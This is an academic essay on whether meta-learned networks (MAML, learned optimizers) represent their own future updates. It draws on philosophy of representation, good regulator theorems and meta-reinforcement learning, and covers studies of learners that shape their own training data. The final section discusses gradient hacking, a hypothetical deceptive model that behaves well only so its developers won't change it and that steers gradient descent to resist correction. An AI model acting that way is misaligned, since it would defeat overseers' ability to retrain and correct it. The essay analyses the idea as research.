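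Nobody has shown that a realistic MAML network contains anything like b. On MiniImageNet, the tasks share mostly the network's features. The network can also classify images with these features without any update, so they support recognition in general, not just adaptation. Zhang and colleagues' language model is more promising, because a rank-1 change to its starting weights was enough to improve adaptation to many different texts. But the experimenters didn't test whether that change affects only adaptation.

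The learned optimizers fit this criterion well. A single mode reproduced nearly all the behaviour of the optimizer that matched tuned momentum on linear regression, so altering that mode would alter every run. The optimizer for handwritten digits had several such modes, so the case for a single state is weaker there.

The control also passes. Hübotter and colleagues' conventionally trained classifier relied on the same features each time they adapted it to a new image. Even in the toy model, any value of b meets the ordinary training objective as long as a is 0, and halving b would still cut the effect of every update to a quarter. A common cause is worth looking for, because without one there is no particular state to discuss, but finding one doesn't show whether meta-training put it there.

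### Can it be wrong?

MAML's meta-training sets b to 2 to suit a step of 0.25, so 2 is the wrong value at any other step size. Ordinary training might also happen to set b to 2, but nothing in that training depends on what b would do in a later update, so the value can't be called right or wrong for one.

The same reasoning applies to the start of 0.1, which loses its advantage if someone doubles the step. Repeating the meta-training with a step size of 0.2 moves the start to 0.9, so there is even a lawful connection of the kind Dretske requires. The start carries information about the simulated updates, and developers then rely on it for real ones. If the real updates differ from the simulated ones, the start is guiding behaviour in a situation other than the one that shaped it, much as the frog's signal does when the frog snaps at a pellet.

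A sceptic will say that this confuses failing with being mistaken. A key stops working when someone changes the lock, but it doesn't become false, and no one thinks that a failing heart misrepresents anything. Mathematicians can calculate the right value of b or of the start, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a locksmith can also measure the right depth for a cut in a key.

Ordinary training would also settle on 0.1 if it sampled the flat task 81 times as often as the steep one. On a function-based account, the MAML start could then misrepresent an update while the ordinarily trained start could not, even though no experiment on the two numbers would reveal a difference. Defenders can accept this, because history also matters for a perfect forgery of a banknote, which differs from the real thing only in its history. But they then have to admit that the content makes no difference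 to what the network does next, since it would do the same from either start.

A learned optimizer offers a more convincing kind of error. Its velocity sums up recent gradients, so when the slope of the loss turns sharply, the velocity still points the old way and carries the parameter too far until new gradients correct it. The error arises within a single run and the optimizer recovers from it, which a key or a fixed starting point cannot do. The readout uses the velocity as a guide to the present at every step, and meta-training shaped the two to work together. This counts against the objection that the velocity is still an accurate record of the past and that the only mistake is to use it as a guide to the present.

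### Does anything use it?

Dennett's followers would reject this test. Spitzer says that a system doesn't use its tacit representations, because a tacit representation is whatever gives the system its ability. Millikan would object that this leaves out what gives a state its content. The disagreement is partly about what the word "representation" is for, and neither side can settle it with an experiment.

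In a hand-written momentum optimizer, β is a number that the programmer sets and the program reads whenever it updates the velocity. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' learned optimizer stores no such number, so they had to infer its β from the behavior of the whole recurrent network. The two optimizers could make nearly identical updates, but only the hand-written one represents β explicitly. On Dennett's view, the learned one represents β tacitly. Cummins would say that it executes a rule without representing it, as a rubber band executes the rule of stretching when pulled.

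The transition function writes the velocity, a record of recent gradients, and the readout uses it to change the parameters. A single learned optimizer can therefore contain both a record that it uses and a rule that it merely follows.

The update rule is the obvious candidate for the user of a MAML start, since it takes the starting parameters and changes them. But plain gradient descent does that with any parameters, including random ones. Meta-training also fits the starting parameters to the rule without changing the rule. MAML++ comes closer to what Millikan describes, because it learns the step sizes together with the starting parameters, so each suits the other. Even then, the rule stays outside the network. Cummins makes a parallel point about a chess program on a disk, which the computer reads but which isn't something the program itself knows about chess.

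Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, distinguishes two ways of attributing mental states that people can't put into words. One attributes them to the person as a whole, and the other to some part of the person's information-processing machinery. The same sentence can make a stronger claim in the second sense than in the first. We could ascribe the content to the network and its update rule together, but saying that they are prepared for a certain kind of task does little more than describe how well they perform. Saying that a particular weight represents the step size is a claim about a mechanism, and experimenters could refute it by changing that weight and observing the result.

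### Does the label explain anything?

We fully know the mechanism for the flat and steep tasks. The starting point of 0.1 is a weighted average of the two optima, and simple arithmetic gives its loss after a step of any size. Saying that 0.1 also tacitly represents the coming update doesn't help us predict anything new.

Large networks are a harder case because nobody has a formula for them, and they give Dennett's side its best argument. The remark about the queen let an opponent plan a game without reading the program. Similarly, developers who know that a network is ready for one small step on a certain kind of image can foresee trouble from a large step without inspecting its weights. But they could make the same forecast from the training log, which records that the network was meta-trained for one small step, and Ramsey has no reason to dispute that history. The chess remark was informative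 because no one had set out to write a program that brought its queen out early, so that tendency would not have appeared in any log.

By that standard, the label fits the learned optimizers more easily. The log for the optimizer trained on linear regression would contain only random problems and an average loss. Once the researchers described one of its modes as a velocity, they knew which part to run alone and which value to compare with theory. Ramsey could fairly reply that momentum is itself a mechanism, so they had only found a better mechanical description. But the optimizer keeps moving a parameter for a while after its gradient has dropped to zero. The natural explanation is that its state stands in for earlier gradients, and standing in for something absent is much of what people want a representation to do.

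The pretrained network has a good claim to tacit knowledge of facts about the world. If Budding is right, saying that a language model tacitly knows where the Eiffel Tower is lets a researcher predict how editing the model will change its answers to questions nobody has yet asked it. But that knowledge is about the Eiffel Tower, and it doesn't follow that the model represents anything about its own future updates.

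### Keys and crickets

A master key can open a lock made years after it, provided the locksmith kept to the same system, but it doesn't represent locks. Handling tasks that no one has seen before therefore doesn't distinguish a MAML initialization from a key, though it is part of why people resist the comparison.

The female cricket is a better comparison for someone who favours tacit representation. She finds a mate by turning towards the male's song, which she can do mostly because of how her body is built. Her breathing tube transmits sound best at the frequency of her own species' song, and each burst of song sets off another turn and a few more steps. The philosopher Andy Clark concludes that she needs nothing worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer replies that her body tacitly represents how to find a mate, because natural selection shaped it for that purpose. A MAML start,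 like the cricket's ear, was shaped by how well earlier versions did, and no engineer knew in advance what form it should take, so anyone who accepts Spitzer's conclusion about the cricket should accept it for MAML.

But Dretske's condition is stricter than that. A representation must have the function of carrying information, so carrying it isn't enough. A key carries information about its lock, since a locksmith could work out most of the lock from it, but its function is to open the door. The function of a MAML initialization is to leave a low loss after an update, and any information it carries about updates is a by-product. Spitzer says that a calculator's circuits have the function of carrying information about how to do arithmetic, but it seems more accurate to say that their function is to do arithmetic. The optimizer's velocity is different because it contributes to the result only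 by storing information about past gradients.

A MAML start is a tacit representation in Dennett's generous sense, which also covers crickets and calculators, but there is little reason to call it one in any stricter sense. A second use for the same state would strengthen the case. A hotel's bedroom door, lift and gym can all read the same number from a key card, so a single wrong number explains why the card fails at all three. A network might use the weights that prepare it for an update to choose the size of the step as well, or to predict its score afterwards. Changing those weights should then disturb the adaptation, the choice and the prediction in matching ways. MAML's training does not encourage such a second use, because it rewards only the loss after the update.

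## Would it represent the network itself or only the tasks ahead?

Someone who accepts Dennett's generous sense of tacit representation still has to say what a MAML initialization represents. It could represent the tasks the network is likely to meet or how updates will move the network's own parameters, and only the second could amount to self-knowledge.

### The start as a guess about tasks

Bayesian statistics can make precise the view that the start is about tasks. When the delivery company opens a branch, it has no trips there to learn from, but it can use its other branches to judge which rates are plausible. It can express this judgment as a prior, which is a probability distribution over the rates before any data arrives. After the first trip, the company updates the prior to a posterior, which is a compromise between the earlier expectation and the new evidence.

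In a hierarchical model, each task j has its own parameters $\phi_j$, and the prior over them depends on parameters θ that all tasks share. A method called empirical Bayes chooses the θ that makes the data from all past tasks, X, most probable:

$$p(X \mid \theta) = \prod_j \int p(x_j \mid \phi_j)\, p(\phi_j \mid \theta)\, d\phi_j$$

The integral averages over every value that a task's parameters might have, which is far too much computation for a neural network. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, replace it with a single estimate, $\hat\phi_j$, and score that estimate on fresh examples from the task:

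$$-\log p(X \mid \theta) \approx \sum_j -\log p(x_j^{\text{fresh}} \mid \hat\phi_j), \qquad \hat\phi_j = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_j(\theta)$$

If the loss is the negative logarithm of the data's probability, as most common losses are, this is MAML's objective.

The estimate counts as Bayesian because a gradient step usually stops short of the task's optimum, so it also compromises between the starting point and the evidence. For linear regression with squared error, the match is exact. After k steps, gradient descent arrives at the most probable parameters under a bell-shaped prior centred on θ. With one parameter and a curvature of a, the variance of that prior is:

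$$Q = \frac{(1-\alpha a)^{-k} - 1}{a}$$

In a congested city, where the curvature is 8, one step of size 0.1 raises the delivery rate from 2.6 to 4.52. The formula gives a variance of 0.5. A Bayesian who expected a rate of about 2.6, with that variance and a matching assumption about the noise in trip times, would also estimate 4.52 after the first trip.

For neural networks the match is looser, because a few steps need not lead to the most probable parameters under any prior we could write down. Grant and colleagues still used the idea to replace the single estimate with a bell curve around it, which let them sample many possible curves from a few points. The sampled curves were all sine waves, and they differed more when the points were less informative. On MiniImageNet, the change raised accuracy from 48.7% to 49.4%, well within the margin of error. But in these experiments they set the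 width of the prior by hand instead of getting it from the starting parameters.

MAML also doesn't start where a belief about tasks should be centred. With plenty of trips from every branch, full empirical Bayes would centre a bell-shaped prior on the average of the correct rates, 3.5, whereas MAML starts at 2.6. In the example with a flat and a steep task, the average of the optima is 0.5 and MAML starts at 0.1. The difference arises because MAML drops the integral and chooses θ for where the update ends up rather than for how probable θ makes the tasks.

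The prior's variance is also odd, because it is 0.5 in a city but 0.125 in a town, even though the start and the step size are the same. A prior in the strict sense is settled before anyone knows which kind of branch it will be, but part of this one comes from the update rule and the new data. Grant and colleagues write that choosing an update rule amounts to choosing a prior, so even a Bayesian description of the start's content has to include how the network will change.

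### The same tasks with a different step

The case for self-representation is easiest to see if we keep the flat and steep tasks exactly as they were and vary only the size of the planned update:

| Step size | Best start |
|---|---|
| 0 (no update) | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.111 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 |

As the step size rises to 0.111, the update corrects more of the error on the steep task, so the starting point can move to the flat task's optimum. Above 0.111, the update overshoots on the steep task, and the starting point has to move back to limit the resulting error.

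If the best start represented only the tasks, it would be the same in every row. It varies, so it carries some information about how the network will change. But it isn't enough to recover the update rule, because different rules can have the same best start. A start of 0.1 is best for one step of size 0.1, one step of size 0.122 or two steps of size 0.077. A start of 0.9 suits both a step size of 0.2 and a network that will never change.

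We also can't tell from the start whether the step is longer or the loss is steeper. If we halve the curvature of both tasks and double the step size to 0.2, the best start is 0.1 again, because the fraction of the error that an update removes depends only on the product of step size and curvature. The curvature depends on both the network's design and the data. So the start carries information about a relation between the update rule and the tasks, and someone who knew one could use the start to narrow down the other.

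The parameter b in Arnold and colleagues' toy model is the best candidate in these examples for a parameter that is about the update and not the tasks. It should equal $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ for inputs of size 1. Given the size of the inputs, b identifies the step size exactly and carries no information about which lines will come up.

### Being about oneself without knowing it

Still, b could carry information about the step size without representing it, as smoke does with fire. Even if b passes the previous section's tests for representation, representing something that happens to be oneself is different from representing it as oneself.

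Suppose a driver reads that cars with certain chassis numbers have faulty brakes. Her car is one of them, but she has never looked up its number. Her new belief covers her own car, and in that sense is about it, but she still drives home as usual. The belief affects what she does only once she realises that her car is one of those affected.

A MAML network does not represent the step size as a fact about its own future. If it did, and a developer doubled the step size from 0.1 to 0.2, the network would have to move its starting point from 0.1 to 0.9 before the update. Instead, the starting point stays where it is, because the network receives no information about the change and has no means of acting on it.

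A defender could reply that this asks too much. A hungry animal doesn't need the thought that the empty stomach is its own, because its hunger can only make that animal eat. Likewise, b can only affect updates to the network that contains it, so its content might be about the network simply because of where b is. That seems right about hunger, but hunger rises and falls with the state of the stomach, and the animal acts on it. During use, b has nothing to track and stays at 2 until an update arrives, whatever the size of the step.

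Irie and colleagues' self-referential matrix fits the comparison better. The matrix computes and applies a new step size for each update to its own weights, so the step size is about the matrix without needing a label. This is plausibly a case of a network using a quantity about itself. It is less clear whether the step size represents anything, since Irie and colleagues could not interpret how it varied.

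### Must a good regulator contain a model?

One argument seems to avoid these difficulties. It relies on a well-known theorem, usually summarised as the claim that anything that successfully controls a system must contain a model of that system. According to this argument, a meta-trained network must contain a model of how its own parameters change, because it reliably brings them to good values.

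The theorem comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They consider a system in state S, a regulator that takes an action R, and an outcome Z that the two determine together. For instance, S could be the temperature of the water entering a boiler, R the heater's setting, and Z the temperature at the tap. The probabilities of the states are fixed. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is:

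$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k)$$

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state, $R = h(S)$. Suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes takes an action leading to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes one leading to a different outcome, $z_2$. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the outcome more predictable, so the regulator is not optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the actions taken in a given state therefore have the same result, and the simplest one always takes the same action in that state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions correspond to the system's states.

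The conclusion is much weaker than the slogan. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, but dismiss them as unnecessarily complex. An outcome can also be predictable and still be bad. And their definition of a model includes constant functions. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) describes a golf course where the ground slopes so that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator there, and it counts as a model of where the hole is.

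MAML's starting parameters are a constant of this kind, because they are the same whichever task comes next. If they met the theorem's other conditions, they would count as a model of the next task, but by the same standard they would also count as a model of unrelated things, such as tomorrow's weather.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the paper's title and summary possibly "the most misleading" he has seen in mathematics. He notes that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it could copy its input to its output and qualify. At most, the theorem shows that a good regulator behaves like one that works out the state first and then acts on it. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to regulators that see only part of their surroundings, and stresses that all these versions concern behaviour and leave the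 internal structure open. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still grants "entirely" that regulation needs internal models, and objects only to inferring consciousness from them.

### What a controller has to copy

Control theory has a more rigorous relative of the theorem, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham established for linear systems in 1976. When a car on cruise control climbs a long, steady hill, the engine must keep supplying extra power even after the car reaches the right speed and the error is zero. The controller can't derive that extra power from a zero error, so it has to store the amount. On a road that rises and falls in a regular rhythm, it would need to generate a matching rhythm internally.

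Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives a general version with four assumptions:

- The whole system settles into a pattern that the outside world determines.
- The error eventually falls to zero.
- The outside world affects the controller only through the error, so when the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present one.
- The controller's states over time contain enough information to identify the state of the outside world.

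The controller's states therefore correspond one to one with those of the outside world and change in the same sequence. Wonham adds that keeping regulation perfect when the system's parameters vary requires both error feedback and an internal model. He leaves learning and adaptation as open questions.

Thobani argues that this notion of a model is still too weak. The length of a bicycle's suspension spring matches the height of the ground under the wheel, and with suitable definitions the spring meets every condition. But it only follows the ground and can't predict what comes next. Thobani argues that it wouldn't be enough to also require that the outside world stop affecting the controller once the error is zero, because with sufficiently contrived definitions, even a rock containing a natural clock can match the rhythm of the waves. He thinks a real model must make predictions that the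 system can use to guide its behaviour.

Gradient descent resembles the cruise control. It changes a parameter while the gradient is non-zero and stops when the gradient reaches zero. On a task with a single optimum, enough updates of a suitable size will bring the parameter to that optimum and keep it there. The principle's "model" is then the adapted parameter, which copies the task. A network with random starting parameters would end up with the same model, so the principle doesn't explain what meta-training adds. It also doesn't apply to MAML after a single update, because regulation is still far from perfect, especially on the flat task.

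If a task's optimum drifted at a steady speed, plain gradient descent would always lag behind it. To track it perfectly, the update rule would need something like a velocity, which keeps the parameter moving while the gradient is zero. The value of this velocity would be a copy of the drift in the task, even though it sounds like self-knowledge because it would encode how the network's own parameter should change.

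### What the repaired theorems require

Researchers have since looked for conditions under which a system must contain a model in a more demanding sense. In Wentworth's repair, the regulator receives information in two rounds. It may keep only a summary, M, of the first round, and then learns in the second which of many possible decisions it faces. If it must always decide optimally while storing as little as possible, and the decisions are varied enough, M has to contain exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states given the first round. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) instead treats both the world and the regulator as computer programs.

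MAML fits the outline of Wentworth's argument but doesn't meet its conditions. Meta-training is the first round, the starting parameters are the summary, and a new task's examples are the second round. But training does not minimise the information in the parameters, and the decisions vary only with the task. Because the update rule is always the same, the starting parameters never have to support different choices for different rules.

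Nayebi (2026) argues in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. In Nayebi's own results, an agent bets on whether an action will have a certain result at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. If it bets well on average across all values of k, its choices reveal its estimate of that result's probability, and the estimate becomes more accurate as n grows. With only one attempt per bet, the agent can do well without an accurate model, which Nayebi considers the classic pitfall of the good regulator theorem.

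Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but treat the model as something an observer attributes to the regulator. The observer picks a set of good joint states of the agent and its environment, then a subset that the pair never leaves once inside. Each agent state then stands for the belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany it. If a thermostat's heater is off only when the room is between 21 and 25 degrees, "off" can count as the belief that the room is in that range. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs update consistently as the agent acts and receives information.

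The theorem covers every good regulator, but some of the models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its model of the door never changes. A MAML initialization is much the same before any data arrives.

This version of the theorem deals directly with systems that regulate themselves. An animal that keeps its body temperature steady is a good regulator, but the model the theorem attributes to it is of its environment. By analogy, a network that kept its parameters within good limits would have a model of whatever lies outside it, including the tasks, the data and, if it is in the training code, the step size.

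However, the observer decides what counts as the agent. If the agent is a learned optimizer, its environment is the network it trains, and the optimizer models that network's parameters. In TTT-E2E, the language model that updates some of its layers as it reads, we could treat the fixed layers as the agent and the changing ones as its environment. If the fixed layers kept the changing ones in a good state, the theorem would let us attribute beliefs to them about another part of the same model. Engineers might find that description useful, but it depends on where the observer draws the boundary, so it can't settle whether the language model represents itself.

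A training set-up could force a network to register its update rule. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that must act well in several environments without being told which one they are in. They prove that if two environments require incompatible actions in the same situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memory states for them. If the agent always reaches that situation and its loss is at most a tenth of the loss from a wrong action, then, ignoring discounting, its memory states in the two environments must differ by at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. If one action works in both, the theorem requires no difference. To show that the memory also contains the rules by which the environment changes, Yamin and colleagues have to assume that the memory can be used to predict the value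 of many further goals.

For the flat and steep tasks, the environments would be step sizes of 0.1 and 0.2, each occurring half the time. Before each update, the network would receive a clue about which step size was coming and choose a start of 0.1 or 0.9. The average summed loss after the update is 0.31 if it always chooses 0.9, 1.19 if it always chooses 0.1, and 0.16 if it chooses according to the clue. To come close to 0.16, the network would need an internal state that differed with the step size. That would be better evidence that it represents the update than anything in a standard MAML start. It still wouldn't show that the network treated the step size as a fact about itself, because the proof would apply equally well to a network choosing starting parameters for another network.

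## Does meta-training reward a model for steering its own updates?

In most of the experiments so far, the model had no influence on the data it learned from. For example, its answer to one image did not affect which image came next. But a robot that learns from rewards produces its training data through its own actions, and so does a chatbot if its developer later trains it on its conversations. In such cases, an outer loop that rewards performance after an update can also reward outputs that lead to better updates.

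Suppose the delivery app also chooses which order a new branch delivers first. The branch is in a small town, where the right rate is 2 minutes per kilometre. The app starts at 3 and updates the rate once, with a step size of 0.1.

| First order | Loss on that order | Rate after the update | Loss on the next 1-kilometre trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilometre away | 1 | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| 2 kilometres away | 4 | 2.2 | 0.04 |

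The longer trip makes the app's first prediction worse, but it produces a larger gradient and therefore a better rate. An app trained to minimize its loss on the current order will learn to pick the shorter trip, while one meta-trained to minimize its loss after the update can learn to pick the longer one.

### The two terms of the meta-gradient

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Let $p_\theta(D)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters θ collects the data D, and let $\theta'_D$ be its parameters after an update on that data. If $R(\theta'_D)$ is the reward the updated policy can expect, the outer loop should maximise:

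$$J(\theta) = \sum_D p_\theta(D)\, R(\theta'_D)$$

The starting parameters matter in two ways, since they affect both which data the policy collects and where the update begins. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_D p_\theta(D)\,\nabla_\theta R(\theta'_D) \;+\; \sum_D R(\theta'_D)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(D)$$

The first term is the one MAML computes for image tasks, and it treats the data as fixed. The second term makes the policy more likely to collect data that it did well after learning from, regardless of the reward it earned while collecting that data.

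If the app chooses the far order with probability p, its expected loss after the update is 0.04p + 0.64(1 − p), or 0.64 − 0.6p. The slope of −0.6 comes entirely from the second term of the gradient, so an outer loop that follows only the first term gets no signal to raise p.

There are too many possible D to sum over, so researchers estimate the second term from samples. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, this term equals the average of $R(\theta'_D)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(D)$. This is the formula behind REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes actions more probable when reward follows them, except that here the reward is measured after the update.

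When the data are fixed, $p_\theta(D)$ does not depend on θ, so the second term is zero. This holds for MAML on images and for TTT-E2E, which is meta-trained on existing texts even though the finished model takes learning steps on its own writing.

### Giving credit for collecting data

The original MAML code for reinforcement learning used only the first term. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derived both terms, added the missing one, and called the result E-MAML. Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *ProMP*, attribute the omission to an oversight. MAML's objective includes the starting policy's effect on the data it collects, but the usual software shortcut for estimating reward gradients gives wrong second derivatives, so the computed gradient omits that effect.

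Stadie and colleagues tested E-MAML on Krazy World, a grid game in which the meaning of the colours and the effect of the controls change from one world to the next. The player has to find out which squares give points, which block the way and which are deadly. E-MAML learned faster than MAML and checked more types of square, although MAML eventually reached a similar score. In a set of mazes, MAML typically learned only to avoid the walls, while E-MAML occasionally solved the maze. The researchers expected the new term to encourage exploration, but they say the validity of this interpretation "remains an open question".

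Rothfuss and colleagues found a clearer difference in a simpler test. The goal was in one of four corners, and the agent received a reward only when it came close to the right one. MAML never learned to search. E-MAML learned to wander along long, random paths, and after updating it slightly missed the target. The trouble is that E-MAML gives every action in a batch of attempts the same credit, so it can't tell which of them made the update good. The researchers' own method instead gives each attempt τ this credit:

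$$\text{credit}(\tau) = \alpha\, g_\tau \cdot g_{\text{after}}$$

Here $g_\tau$ is the gradient that the attempt contributes to the update, and $g_{\text{after}}$ is the direction that would further improve the updated policy. An attempt gets more credit if its gradient is large and points in that direction. With this method, the agent learned to visit each corner in turn and then go straight to the goal.

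On six simulated walking and running tasks, E-MAML did about as well as MAML, and Rothfuss and colleagues' complete method beat both. They attribute E-MAML's lack of a clear advantage over MAML to its crude credit assignment. The tasks may also have been too easy for exploration to help. Stadie and colleagues complain that Half-Cheetah, one of the simulated robots in that comparison, can be trained from a random start in only a few gradient steps.

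It is also hard for a single policy to search widely and then, after a few updates, go straight to a goal. In *MAME*, Gurumurthy, Kumar and Sycara (2019) therefore trained a separate policy solely to collect data that will make another policy's update useful. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applied the same kind of reward to language models. It counts rewards across several attempts at a task, so an early attempt that uncovers information can be rewarded through later ones. The agent carries that information forward through feedback and its own reflections. SEAL also rewards a model for useful self-edits, which are data the model writes for its own update.

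In all these systems, developers want the model to influence what it learns. The same incentive can also appear where they don't want it.

### Short-sighted learners that start to invest

A news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting readers' clicks better, or by changing its readers so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learner will do the second. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and suspected that adding an outer loop could reveal it.

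Their outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies the learners' settings, such as the step size. Because it copies whole sets of parameters, it can directly favour parameters whose outputs lead to better data, even though, unlike MAML, it doesn't differentiate through updates.

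In the prediction test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both have a mean of zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one particular number, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number now, but removes the other number's variance at the next step. A learner passes the test if it ignores this opportunity.

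In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a learner plays against its past self. It cooperates or defects each round, and its reward depends on both that choice and its choice in the previous round.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next round's. A learner averages −0.5 per round if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates. The inner loop uses only the current reward, so the learner should defect, and the researchers count cooperation as a failure. They wanted a learner that ignores future rewards, since such a learner gains nothing by changing its own data.

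Without an outer loop, learners trained by ordinary gradient descent or REINFORCE passed both tests almost every time. With population-based training, they often failed, making worse predictions or accepting lower rewards to do better at later steps. Among populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, failures were more common in the larger ones, which are more likely to contain a learner that happens to make this trade. Failures were also more common when the outer loop ran at shorter intervals, because it had more chances to copy such a learner.

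Cooperation appeared even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop selects only on the latest reward. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between rounds. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is likely to score 0, while a habitual defector scores −0.5. Selection therefore favours cooperators, even though cooperating never raises the reward for the same round.

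Separate experiments tested the two explanations. With REINFORCE as an outer loop maximising total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, has no outer loop but is open to the misleading correlation. It settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting condition. An outer loop is therefore not the only way to reveal the incentive.

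The third experiment simulated a news page with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small network predicted which article a reader would click, and the simulation put that article at the top. Seeing an article there made that type of reader more interested in similar ones, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. Some change in the readership was therefore inevitable, and the experiment tested whether an outer loop would increase it.

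The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without population-based training, which selected them for accuracy every ten steps. This outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the readership had typically shrunk to a single type.

More accurate recommenders might change their readers more with or without the outer loop, so the fairest comparison is between recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop caused more change than those without it, but below 60% they caused less. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The results held in other simulation settings as long as the reader types were about equally common at the start and the mix of readers changed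 faster than their interests.

### Moving learners between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping. Each learner acts in its own copy of the environment and moves to another copy at the next step, so the benefit of its cooperation goes to whichever learner arrives next. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the outer loop compares their scores, so a learner that cooperates helps only its rivals.

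Context swapping reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary learners in both the prediction test and the game. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, no run in the Q-learning experiments settled on cooperation.

Swapping recommenders between copies of the simulation failed in the news experiment. It had no significant effect on how fast or how far the readership changed under population-based training, and it mainly hampered learning when that training wasn't used. The researchers think this is because each recommender changes its own readers, so the copies drift apart and a recommender that suits one may not suit the next. Swapping works when the copies stay interchangeable, but real groups of readers would not stay that way.

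The models are very small, and the news simulation had its feedback effects built in. But the tests show that an outer loop can change a learner's behavior without changing the loss or reward it receives.

### Outer loops that nobody designed

Developers can create a similar loop simply by releasing a model and training its successor on what people publish. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) had a 4-billion-parameter language model attempt planning puzzles. A program checked the answers, standing in for users who share only good results. The researchers fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions and repeated the process. After five rounds, it solved about three times as many puzzles in two of the three domains and five times as many in the third.

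They also proved that this is a special case of REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for outputs that pass the filter and 0 for the rest. In real use, the filter would be people choosing what to keep, so nobody would have written down the reward, and it could conflict with the model's safety training. The reward here depends on the outputs, not on their effect on the next version of the model. But if a developer ran several lines of models and kept whichever did best after retraining, that selection would work much like Krueger and colleagues' outer loop.

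Ordinary training can also change how a model absorbs later updates. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that made-up names stood for famous people. Each statement carried one of two random tags, one for statements that agreed with the questions and answers in the training data and the other for statements that contradicted them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new tagged statements without any questions. When later asked about the new names, the model relied more on statements with the reliable tag.

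The researchers compare the result to MAML because the first round of training left the model's parameters where later updates had more useful effects. The effect was small, though stronger in larger models. In one test, statements with a completely new tag had more influence than statements with the reliable tag, which the researchers cannot explain. A model that writes some of its own training data could in principle use such tags to influence its updates, but nothing in this experiment rewarded a model for doing so.

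### Steering on purpose

In Krueger and colleagues' tests, the outer loop kept learners that shaped their data without intending to. Gradient hacking is the hypothesis that a model might do something similar deliberately. In *Gradient hacking*, Hubinger (2019) describes a model that pursues its own goal and behaves as its developers want only so that they won't change it. He suggests that such a model could "cause gradient descent to update it in a particular way".

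Hubinger's main example is a model that checks whether its goal has changed and fails badly if it has. Small changes to the goal would then raise the loss, which might keep training from changing it. He also worries that a model could steer training towards a version of itself that behaves just as badly but lacks the deceptive reasoning that an inspection might detect.

One reader of Hubinger's essay objected that gradient descent would move right into the ridge. Suppose training pushes a parameter θ from 0 towards 1, with a loss of (θ − 1)², and the model adds 100 to the loss whenever θ exceeds 0.5. The slope at 0 is −2 with or without this penalty, because the slope depends only on the loss near 0. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves θ to 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and then 0.59, past the threshold.

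A failure that grows gradually would affect the slope, but it runs into another problem. Let s(θ) be the amount of deliberate failure, which is never negative, and let w be a positive parameter that sets its strength:

$$L = (\theta - 1)^2 + w\,s(\theta), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = 2(\theta - 1) + w\,s'(\theta), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = s(\theta)$$

To push θ back, s has to be rising at that point, so it must already be above zero. The slope with respect to w is then positive, so gradient descent reduces w. In this simple case, the model can steer only while it incurs extra loss, and training weakens whatever causes that loss. Hubinger accepts that gradient descent would probably remove a check that was actually making the model fail, but replies that the model has to avoid ever reaching that point.

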